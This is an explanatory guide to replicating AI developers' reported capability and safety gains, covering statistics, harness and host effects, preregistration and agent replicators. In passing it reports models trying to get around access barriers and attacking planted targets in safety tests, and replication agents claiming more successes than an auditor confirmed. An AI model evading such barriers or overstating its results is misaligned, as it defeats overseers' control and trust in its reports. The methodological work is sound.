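# Replicating AI developers' reported safety and capability gains with two-stage designs

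## What a reported gain is and what counts as replicating it

AI developers publish test results with each major model they release, some in the launch announcement and more in a longer document called the system card. The system card covers both capability (mathematics, programming, medicine) and safety (refusing dangerous requests, respecting restrictions). Researchers publish similar results in papers on new ways of training or prompting a model. The results usually compare a new model or method with another one, called the *baseline*. A *reported gain* is the difference that the developer or researchers claim between the two.

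Replicating a reported gain means testing whether the difference exists and how large it is. Repeating the test and comparing the numbers is not enough, because scores vary by chance and effects tend to be smaller the second time. A study just large enough to detect the reported difference can easily miss a real difference half that size. To address this problem, replication projects in the social sciences have used a two-stage design, in which researchers test a first sample, stop if the result is clear, and otherwise add a second sample and test the two together. No large AI replication project appears to have used this design yet, so applying it to AI results is still a proposal.

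### The parts of a reported gain

Suppose a system card reports that a new model scores 78% and the old one 70%. The models' names may not identify exactly which versions produced those scores. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of them, and so may differ from the launch figures. Outside testers can also reach the wrong model. When several organisations tried to test Claude Fable 5, the public version of an Anthropic model with extra safeguards, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

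A reported gain also depends on the set of questions, say 500 of them, and on the harness, which is the software that gives the model its prompts and tools, extracts an answer from its output, and scores that answer. Two harnesses can give the same model different scores on the same questions, for instance because one prompts it to reason at length first and the other prompts it to answer immediately.

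Sampling settings can also change a score. A language model writes by drawing each next word, or piece of a word, at random from weighted options, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide to model testing, gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one third to certainty. Its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets every question where its chance was above one half right and the rest wrong, which raises its expected score to 75%. The change in temperature alone adds about 8 points, as much as the invented gain.

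It also matters how many runs a score is based on. A model that draws its words at random can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, and a score may come from one attempt per question or an average of several. If the claim is about a training method, the training itself must be repeated, and it starts from random numbers that depend on a "seed". *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) cites an extreme case in which sixteen training runs of LeNet5, a small neural network, differed only in their seeds and ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

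The remaining difference is 8 percentage points. It can also be described as an 11% rise in the score or a 27% cut in errors (from 30% to 22%), and a developer can quote whichever sounds best. Developers often report safety results as failure rates, where lower is better. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get around a warning or access barrier in 19% of attempts, against 64% for the baseline, GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reported gain of 45 percentage points.

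### A score and a gain can fail separately

Suppose the harness grades too leniently and adds 3 points to each model's score. The correct scores are then 75% and 67% rather than the published 78% and 70%, but the gain is still 8 points. Suppose instead that the harness misreads the old model's answer format and marks 20 of its correct answers as wrong. On a 500-question test, that lowers its score by 4 points. The new model's 78% is accurate, but the old model should have scored 74%, so half of the reported gain is an artefact. If the harness had misread 40 correct answers this way, there would be no real gain.

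So a replicator who confirms only the headline 78% has not yet tested the claim. Miller makes the related point that a score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly next to other models' scores. Yet developers often don't measure the baseline themselves. Anthropic states in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that its figures for other developers' models generally come from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, though it ran some of the tests itself.

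*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), by the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, describes two older cases in which the choice of comparison made a gain look larger. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with GPT-4's scores from March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which Chan had scores for both. In the second case, OpenAI let GPT-4o reason step by step on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and reported its 88.7% beside the scores of models that had answered without that help. Under the same conditions as the other models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8%, so equal treatment reduces GPT-4o's lead over it from 1.9 points to 0.4.

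Chan's impression from using the models was still that Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 version. An invalid comparison leaves a claim unsupported, but the claim may still be true.

Mistakes in evaluating the new model also change the reported gain. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, to correct a misconfiguration. The company said it had corrected only Astra's values, so the gains over GPT-5.6 Sol changed too.

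### Re-runs, robustness checks and replications

The Center for Open Science, which has led several large replication projects, calls the vocabulary for checking results "kind of a mess". Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) proposes sorting checks by what the checker changes. A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. A robustness check applies other justifiable analyses to the same data. A replication uses independent data to answer the same question.

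The AI counterpart of a reproduction is a *re-run*, which repeats the test with the same model, questions and settings to see whether it gives the same number. A re-run also repeats any mistakes in the original. Jessica Hullman's 2021 blog post *What is a claim in ML-oriented research* describes how Kapoor and Narayanan re-ran the tests in four political-science papers, each of which claimed that machine learning predicted civil wars better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method. They got the same ranking of the models in all four. But all four had leakage, meaning that information from the test data had got into the training, and after Kapoor and Narayanan fixed this, machine learning still did better in only one.

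HealthBench gives a good example of a *robustness check*. Its scoring can reward long answers, so OpenAI publishes each score with and without an adjustment for length. GPT-5.6 Sol beats the older GPT-5.5 by 0.5 points with the adjustment but loses by 2.8 points without it. The models and the test are the same in both comparisons, so which model is ahead depends on a defensible choice about scoring.

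A *replication* tests the claim on new evidence. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reported that the model succeeded on 42.4% of ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym tests whether models can produce working attacks on known software flaws. Exposure to old flaws could have inflated Astra's result, so OpenAI also tested it on two new benchmarks. This is a replication with new questions, but the developer ran it itself. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme to run such tests independently, on datasets that developers cannot see (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, 2026).

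NIST's *New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A re-run gives evidence about benchmark accuracy, while a replication with new questions gives evidence about generalized accuracy. NIST notes that on GPQA-Diamond, one of the three benchmarks it analysed, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

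The two checks are harder to separate for language models, because repeating a test at normal temperature produces new answers to the same questions. These answers are new but limited evidence. They can show that a gain came from a lucky draw of answers, but not that it depends on those particular questions. The effect of luck can be large. In one of Miller's examples, where difficulty is spread evenly and the model answers each question once, two thirds of the variance in a score comes from the draw of answers and one third from the choice of questions.

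Replications are also never exact. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), an attempt to replicate 274 published claims, gives the example of a 2009 experiment that used President Obama as its stimulus. A replicator today would have to choose between using Obama again and using the current president. Someone testing a claim about a model that its developer has since retired or updated faces a similar choice and has to decide which features of the original were essential to the claim.

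Machine-learning authors use "reproducible" to mean all of this and more. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, sorted 101 papers on the subject and found eight different concerns. The largest group, 19.8%, was about how to decide which of two models is better. Only 16.8% dealt with whether another team can get the same results from the original code and data. According to Desai and colleagues, one tradition uses "reproducibility" to mean reusing the original data and code and "replicability" to mean collecting new data, a second swaps the two words, and a third treats them as synonyms. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the first definitions, but a reader who sees a claim that someone "reproduced" an AI result still has to look up what they held fixed.

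### Standard error, significance and power

If the new model answered 390 of 500 questions correctly, it scored 78%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different figure. The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance. For a right-or-wrong test with score p on n independent questions it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.78 × 0.22/500) ≈ 0.019,

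or 1.9 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate catches the true value about 95% of the time, and here that range runs from roughly 74% to 82%. The formula needs independent questions. When several questions concern the same passage of text it can be badly off: on DROP, a reading test, Miller found a correct standard error three times the naive one.

A gain is less certain than either of the scores behind it, because both scores vary. The standard error is 2.0 points for the old model's 70% and 1.9 points for the new model's score, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.8 points. The 8-point gain is therefore 2.9 standard errors away from zero. If the models were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 4 times in 1,000, and this probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call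 a result *statistically significant* when the p-value is below 0.05, which corresponds to a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) treats a gap of one standard error as very weak evidence, since chance alone produces a larger one 32% of the time, and a gap of five as beyond doubt.

A replicator can usually get a smaller standard error than this calculation gives, because both models answer the same questions and tend to get the same ones wrong. Taking the difference between the models' scores on each question removes the variation in difficulty that they share. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gain falls from 2.8 points to 2.0.

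*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a public comparison of nine models on MMLU and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Other published gaps are clearly significant. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work in a computer terminal, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.6% and Fable 5 scored 24.7%, with standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, according to Anthropic figures on the blog of the software company Vellum. Even if both standard errors were 4.5 points, the gap would be more than four times the standard error of the difference.

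The significance threshold limits how often a study finds a gain that does not exist. *Power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. A study that misses such an effect has produced a *false negative*. With 500 questions and the simpler of the two calculations, power is about 83% if the true gain is 8 points. If the true gain is 4 points, power drops to about 30%, so the replicator will miss a real improvement about seven times in ten, and a nonsignificant result is only weak evidence against a gain of that size.

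### Who pays for each mistake

A replicator can endorse a gain that doesn't exist or dismiss one that does. Researchers customarily accept a 5% chance of the first error and a 20% chance of the second, which amounts to judging a false endorsement worse. Whether that judgement is right depends on the claim being tested.

For an ordinary capability claim, it seems reasonable. If a replicator wrongly endorses the 8-point gain, customers pay to switch to a model no better than the one they had, and researchers build on a method that does nothing. If the replicator wrongly dismisses it, the developer loses credit and users go without a better tool for a while. Money and time are at stake, and people will correct some of the damage as they use the model themselves.

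Chan discusses a study in which OpenAI tested whether access to GPT-4 helped people with five component tasks of making a biological weapon. With GPT-4, students did better on three components and experts on all five. OpenAI treated the components as five separate hypotheses, used a stricter significance threshold for each to correct for multiple testing, and reported no statistically significant effect. Chan argues that the components were parts of a single task, and that the experts' combined improvement was significant. If that is right, the published conclusion was a false negative, which puts the public at risk because they rely on such tests to judge when a model needs stronger safeguards.

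For safety claims, endorsing a false gain is a more visible danger than rejecting a real one. A company that trusts a mistaken report of fewer failures may remove human review or another safeguard, and users and bystanders then bear the harm. In a test with planted targets that the model was supposed to leave alone, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that this result does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. The standard error formula also fails to capture the remaining uncertainty in the test result, because it gives zero when the observed failure rate is zero.

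The harm from falsely dismissing a safety gain is harder to notice. Suppose a new training method cuts some harmful behaviour from 10% of cases to 5%, and an outside researcher tests the old and new models on 200 separate cases each. The study has a power of about 48%, so more often than not it will find no significant difference. Other developers may then pass over the method, and their users will continue to experience failures that it would have prevented.

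## Rebuilding the test from a paper or system card

Testing the hypothetical 8-point gain requires rebuilding the conditions that produced the 78% and 70% scores. System cards and papers rarely include all of them, and guessing some of them wrong can change a score by more than 8 points.

### Fix the claim in one sentence

A workable sentence for the example is "On all 500 questions, without tools and at temperature 1, the new model's average accuracy is 8 percentage points higher than the old model's." If the sentence leaves a detail unspecified, the replicator will have to choose it later, perhaps after seeing which choice favours which model.

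Papers usually report many experiments, so the replicator also has to choose one. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI agents reproduce machine-learning papers. For each paper, they picked the cheapest experiment that still supports the central claim and wrote down its configuration, its reported result and how close a new result must come to it. For SharpZO, a method of adapting models that handle both images and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on one image test. An agent could reach that target without running any competing method, and so without testing SharpZO's claimed improvement.

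### Check which model is answering

The replicator should record both models' full version identifiers, the dates of the runs and any filter between the user and the model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, for example, Anthropic's software screened each prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Through the paid programming interface (API), a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had set Claude Opus 4.8 to retry it. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus answered automatically. The coding app Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log entry, so a tester who read only the output would have attributed Opus's answers to Fable.

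Testers then had to decide how to score the flagged prompts. The company Vals AI scored them two ways, once with Opus retrying the refused questions and once with refusals counted as wrong. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% (2nd place) with the retries and 55.56% (94th place) with refusals counted as wrong. On Vals AI's overall index, the two methods gave scores only 0.22 points apart.

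Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, separated the two models' work. On the tasks that Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8% and Opus passed 15.8%, a gain of 7 points. This is a fair comparison of the two models, but it covers only the roughly 65% of tasks that the filter let through. Across all tasks, including those that Opus finished, Fable's pass rate was 22.0%, which is closer to what a customer would get. The claim sentence has to specify which of the two measures it uses. Anthropic can also retune the filter at any time, so a later re-run under the same model name may take place under different conditions.

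### Recover the questions, prompts and tools

SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real software problems, has 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks, notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of them because of infrastructure problems. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. A model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but on the full set it could score between 66.8% (if it failed all 23 missing tasks) and 71.4% (if it solved them all). A replicator who has the list of omitted tasks can leave them out for both models. Without the list, running both models on all 500 is better, though either score may differ from the published one.

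Some gaps can't be filled. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026) re-ran most of FeedbackEval, a study of which kinds of feedback best help a model repair faulty code. They left out one experiment, which used 100 tasks drawn at random from 230, because the list of tasks and some of the software tests were not public.

Prompts and settings differ even on simple tests. Epoch AI compared four public harnesses for GPQA Diamond and found that they differed in prompt wording, standing instructions to the model and default temperature, which ranged from 0 to 1. When it varied prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and Epoch AI found that the differences were not significant.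 But a test this small could also miss a real difference of several points between prompts.

The replicator should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong, for both models, to catch scoring errors that can create an apparent gain. Many harnesses extract answers by searching the output for a fixed pattern. Others use a second language model to grade the answers or play a customer. The choice of that second model can change the score considerably, so the plan should also state its version.

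When the model works as an agent, the harness matters more. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then dropped the planning tool for Claude 4, so some of the difference between their published scores may come from the tools. Running both models in one standard harness removes that difference, but it may handicap a model trained to use other tools. To replicate a published gain, it seems best to use the developer's harness first, then the standard one as a robustness check.

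Developers also average over different numbers of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic used 5 runs for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.7, while Google used 10 for Gemini 3. A replicator doesn't have to match these numbers, because averaging makes a score more precise without changing its expected value. Suppose that two thirds of the variance in the new model's 78% score comes from random variation in its answers to the same question, as in Miller's example. Then 5 runs per question reduce the standard error from 1.9 points to 1.3, and 25 runs reduce it only to 1.1.

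Majority voting, where the harness scores only the most common of several answers to a question, changes the expected score, so the replicator has to use exactly the same number of answers per question as the original test. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI took the vote over 64 answers for its o1 model and over 8 for o3.

### Test the hosting provider

Anyone can host a model whose weights are public, and many replicators use a hosting company instead of running the model on their own machines. Epoch AI calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in scores. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaged four runs for each, and found that every model's score varied by host.

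Many of the low scores came mainly from how the models were hosted rather than from their ability. Some hosts returned empty or cut-off answers, or rejected requests when too many arrived at once. Others capped answers below the length the test needs, which for gpt-oss 120B is more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The intermediary service failed to pass the reasoning effort setting to one host, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

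Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and marked those that still failed as wrong. It chose this rule to show how much hosts differ, and it normally clears such errors before publishing a score. A replicator should count technical failures separately from wrong answers, because these failures can distort the gain as well as the scores. Hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, so an early test of a new open model against an old one may understate the improvement.

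The harness's request format can also affect scores. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts offer. A replicator can run a short trial on the developer's own service to get a reference score for checking a cheaper host.

### Reproduce the baseline first

The replicator can check the rebuilt test against the old model's published score of 70% before running the new model. If the old model scores 60%, something is probably wrong, and the replicator can look for the fault without knowing whether correcting it will help or hurt the claimed gain.

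Some mismatch between the published score and a re-run is normal. Both use the same questions, so only the draw of answers varies. If that again accounts for two thirds of the variance, and both the developer and the replicator ran each question once, the two scores will differ by less than 4.6 points about 95% of the time. A result anywhere from 65.4% to 74.6% would be compatible with the published 70%. If the replicator runs each question five times, the margin narrows to 3.6 points. More runs can't narrow it much further, because the chance error in the developer's score remains.

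AI agents often skip this kind of check. The most common mistake in the 400 attempts that Salunkhe and colleagues studied was rewriting the method without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers, which happened in 63 attempts. Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against a published figure before using computing time on it.

A re-run can closely match the original scores without reproducing the gain. In the re-run by Lalonde and colleagues, GPT-4o repaired 55.55% of faulty programs on average, close to the original 56.4%. But in the original study, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, showing the model the results of failed tests worked 4.6 points better than just telling it to fix the code. In the re-run, it worked 0.6 points worse. On the study's other set, of 230 tasks, the same advantage grew from 2.4 points to 6.4. Comparing only the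 averages would have hidden both changes, though with so few tasks, chance could explain them.

### Preregister the plan

Preregistering a study means publishing a dated plan before collecting the results. A plan for the invented gain might contain the following.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | New model's accuracy minus old model's, on all 500 questions |
| Models | Full version identifiers for both, run in the same week through the developer's own service |
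| Harness | The developer's released code, at a named version |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no tools, the published token limit, 5 runs per question |
| Refusals | Count as wrong; also report the gain on questions that neither model refused |
| Technical failures | Retry three times, then drop the question for both models |
| Baseline check | Old model scores between 66.4% and 73.6%; if not, look for faults before running the new model |
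| Decision | Sample size and success criterion, fixed before the first run |

The row on refusals shows why the date matters. Vals AI's two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond are 38 points apart. A replicator who saw both before choosing a rule for refusals could confirm or reject almost any claim about the model. Publishing both, as Vals AI did, is a reasonable safeguard when nobody foresaw the problem. Replicators can still depart from an unworkable plan if they report where and why.

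Salunkhe and colleagues followed much of this practice. They set each paper's target, permitted deviation and computing budget before any agent started, and set the grading rules before grading.

### What open weights and code make possible

With open weights, a replicator can keep the exact model indefinitely, run it without a host and set the token limit themselves. Scores can still differ slightly because of software and hardware. Weights alone aren't enough to test a new training method, because the replicator has to train models again, ideally with the original code and data.

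In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) measured how much those materials help. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, then dropped eight because they lacked the necessary data or hardware. They spent at most 40 working hours on each of the remaining 22 and did not contact the original authors. They fully or partly reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%) and five of the fifteen with public data only (33%).

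"Fully" is generous, because it means only that every experiment the team finished agreed with the paper. The team finished all the experiments for only three papers, none of which had shared code. "Partly" could mean that a single experiment agreed. The samples are also small. If sharing code made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). Authors who publish their code may also work more carefully in other ways, so the gap may not be due to the code alone.

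The problems recorded in the study suggest what a replicator might check first. In five papers, the data described did not match the version available online, and four papers did not explain how the data were split into training and test sets. The team reproduced none of those papers, but it reproduced all four papers that did not specify their random seeds.

More recent papers share more of their materials. Salunkhe and colleagues used an AI system to classify 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that 33% released code, data and weights, 44% lacked the weights and 13% released no code.

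### AI agents as replicators

AI agents can now do some of this work cheaply. Salunkhe and colleagues gave 100 of those NeurIPS papers to each of four agents. The best agent for each group of papers reproduced 41% of those with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights, and 15% of those without code. Attempts cost about $12 on average, or about $66 per confirmed success. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the strongest current agents may do better.

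The agents were poor judges of their own work. They claimed 128 successes, but a separate AI auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and the auditor confirmed 10, while the strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, claimed fewer than it had achieved. In another 76 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but missed the target number. No human repeated these experiments, so the misses could be due to an agent's error, an unlucky random seed or a mistake in the paper.

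Agents have done worse than people at this task in the past. On PaperBench, where agents rebuild papers from scratch, the best agent of early 2025 scored 27% on a subset of papers, compared with 41% for human researchers, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) describes Faraday, an agent trained specifically for replication. Faraday is a fairly small language model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, to write the code. In each task, it receives a paper with one results figure blacked out and has an hour on a seventh of one graphics processor to produce the figure from its own experiments. If the original experiment is too large for those limits, Faraday runs a smaller version.

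The study gives no overall rate of successful replication. An AI judge scores each attempt from 0 to 1, and Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks and 60% of the tasks from other sciences. Faraday had trained on the machine-learning tasks, so the 60% figure is the better guide. The judge's rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts, though the experts did not agree strongly with each other either.

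Falck and colleagues acknowledge that Faraday failed to replicate several results they are confident are sound, so a failure by Faraday is little evidence against a paper. Faraday's successes also call for caution because the judge rewards supporting the paper's claim and matching its figure, which could teach an agent to reach the paper's result. This did little harm in training, because the papers were well known and probably mostly right. Falck and colleagues say that a larger collection of papers would need judges that can recognise when a result does not replicate.

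In summer 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, invited the public to use coding agents to reproduce papers from the ICML conference, and offered 750 grants of computing time. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. It found at least one claim false or contested in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some apparent refutations proved wrong on review. Agents can evidently produce many replications quickly, but people still have to check surprising results. *MLRC 2026* invites reproducibility papers to an official track of the NeurIPS conference.

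### Paid access, or none

Most developers' announcements concern models that outsiders can use only through a paid interface. With that access, outsiders can test whether the new model beats the old one on a given set of questions, as long as the developer still offers both, but not why it does. If the developer credits the gain to a new training method, for example, outsiders can't train a second model without that method for comparison.

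Cost and confidentiality limit even the simpler test. Lalonde and colleagues re-ran only two of the original study's five models because thousands of paid requests were too expensive. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps a private set of reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days.

Without weights or paid access, an outsider can still check the arithmetic and whether the developer tested both models under the same conditions, as Chan did for GPT-4o. They can also try a published method on a model they do have, but a failure there would not show that the original result was wrong. Outsiders were limited to these checks for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic never released to the public.

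The remaining option is for the developer to give outside evaluators access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence about them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

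Access terms vary, even for the same evaluator. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version and setup instructions for OpenAI's harness. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. If a developer removes the prompts or harness details during such a review, a second team cannot repeat the test from the report.

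## Why reported effects shrink when they are tested again

Even a test that matches the original in every detail will probably show a smaller gain. Luck plays a part in every measured gain, and people tend to publish, notice and re-test the large ones. Luck helped those gains more than average the first time, and there is no reason to expect the same luck again. A smaller gain in the second test therefore doesn't mean the developer cheated or made a mistake.

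### How a significance threshold inflates results

Suppose 100 teams independently try a new training method that truly adds 4 percentage points to a model's score. Each team compares the improved model with the old one on 500 questions, as in the earlier example. The standard error of the gain is 2.76 points, so a gain must exceed 5.4 points to be statistically significant. About 30 teams will measure a gain that large. If only those 30 publish, the published gains will average 7.2 points, nearly twice the true figure, even though each team ran one honest test and reported its result accurately. Statisticians call this overestimate the *winner's curse*.

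The 7.2 comes from a short calculation. Measure everything in standard errors and call the true effect μ. A team's estimate is then μ + Z, where Z is the luck, a draw from the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The team publishes if the estimate exceeds the threshold c = 1.96, which happens when Z is greater than c − μ. Write a for c − μ, φ for the height of the bell curve and Φ for the share of it below a given point. The average luck among the published results is

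∫ₐ^∞ zφ(z) dz / (1 − Φ(a)).

The slope of φ(z) is −zφ(z), so the integral is just φ(a), and the average published estimate is

μ + φ(c − μ)/(1 − Φ(c − μ)).

In the example, μ is 4/2.76 = 1.45, so c − μ is 0.51. The second term is 0.35/0.30, or about 1.15. The average published estimate is therefore 2.60 standard errors, or 7.2 points.

How badly a significant result overstates the truth depends on how large the true effect is relative to the standard error, and so on the power of the study:

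| True effect (standard errors) | Power | Average significant estimate (standard errors) | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.4 | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 2.5 | 2.5 times |
| 1.45 | 30% | 2.6 | 1.8 times |
| 1.96 | 50% | 2.8 | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 3.2 | 1.1 times |

The formula covers only significant results in the right direction. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, derived a version for significant results in either direction. They proved that the overstatement always falls as power rises, and that a stricter significance threshold increases it. If the 100 teams had to reach p < 0.01 before publishing, their published gains would average 8.5 points.

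When a study has very low statistical power, even the direction of a significant result is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with 6% power, in which significant results exaggerated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them had the wrong sign. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) put the median power of the real clinical trials it examined at 13%. At that power, a significant result overstates the effect by a factor of about 2.9.

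A method that does nothing would still show a significant improvement on the 500-question test 2.5% of the time, and the apparent gain in those cases would average 6.5 points. So if only significant results get published, a reported gain of 6 points on such a test is compatible with no true gain. The invented 8-point gain is better evidence of a real improvement. By the formula, a true gain of about 6.4 points would produce significant results that average 8.

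Medical publishing seems to favor significant results. When van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers, strikingly few lay within two standard errors of zero. But the significance threshold has the same effect if every result is published and replicators re-test only the significant ones.

### The best of several attempts

AI developers can select results without any significance test. Training produces a series of saved versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a developer may test several and announce the best score. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points above the checkpoints' true level.

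To see why, take k independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The highest draw is below x only if all k are, which has probability Φ(x)ᵏ. The derivative of that expression gives the distribution of the highest draw, and its average is

mₖ = ∫ x · kφ(x)Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx.

The highest of several draws from a standard normal distribution averages 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.04 for thirty and 2.51 for a hundred. Multiplying by the standard error gives the spurious gain from reporting the best checkpoint. With a standard error of 2 points, picking the best of ten checkpoints adds 1.54 × 2 = 3.1 points on average. If the developer measured the baseline only once, the reported gain includes all 3.1 points.

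Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's 2006 paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, which showed that it affects any process that ranks options by uncertain estimates. The chosen option falls furthest short of its estimate when all the options are equally good. In simulations that Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007, the shortfall shrank as the options' true values moved apart. A checkpoint that is really 10 points better than the others will nearly always win, even without a lucky score.

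The calculation also assumes that chance affects each checkpoint's score independently. In practice all ten answer the same questions, so an easy set raises every score without favouring any checkpoint. If the choice of questions accounts for a third of the variance, as in Miller's example, and affects all the checkpoints equally, the spurious gain falls from 3.1 points to 2.5.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert measured this kind of inflation in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). They trained 36,000 small image and text models under randomly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate. In each run they picked the best of 30 settings twice, once by test score and once by score on separate validation data, and compared the test scores of the two picks. Picking on the test raised the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, a standard image test, and by as much as 2.8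 points for one model on a small language test. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and test, the average inflation was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs.

Picking settings on the test changed the rankings more when it was done for only one model. When Fregonara and colleagues picked every model's settings on the test, only two adjacent pairs in the rankings swapped places across all five tests, and the top model never changed. When they picked one model's settings on the test and the other models' on validation questions, 18 of the 40 models moved above another model. A replicator therefore needs to know how the developer chose the baseline's settings as well as the new model's.

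Choosing among prompts can inflate scores too. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for good prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the best prompt scored 1 to 3 points above a reference value on the questions used to pick it. This gap probably overstates the winner's curse, because the reference value weights all the shortlisted prompts nearly equally, and some prompts really are better than others.

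More aggressive selection can inflate results further. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) deliberately exploited the feedback from language-model benchmarks that score several tasks at once. This produced large gaps between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones, and often a false winner. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

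### A lucky original or a different test

A gain can also shrink because the second test differs from the first. The new questions may be harder, or the developer may have updated the model. The original figure could then have been correct under the first test's conditions. A larger original sample would have reduced the winner's curse, but it would not have removed the effect of differences between the tests.

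Researchers have built new versions of two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by imitating the way the originals were made. According to Fregonara and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 and by 11–14% on the new ImageNet. The evidence suggested that this was mainly because the new images differed from the old ones, rather than because developers had spent years tuning their models to the old ones. Comparing only a new score with an old one would have suggested a large failure to replicate, even though the models kept their ranking and the differences between them largely remained.

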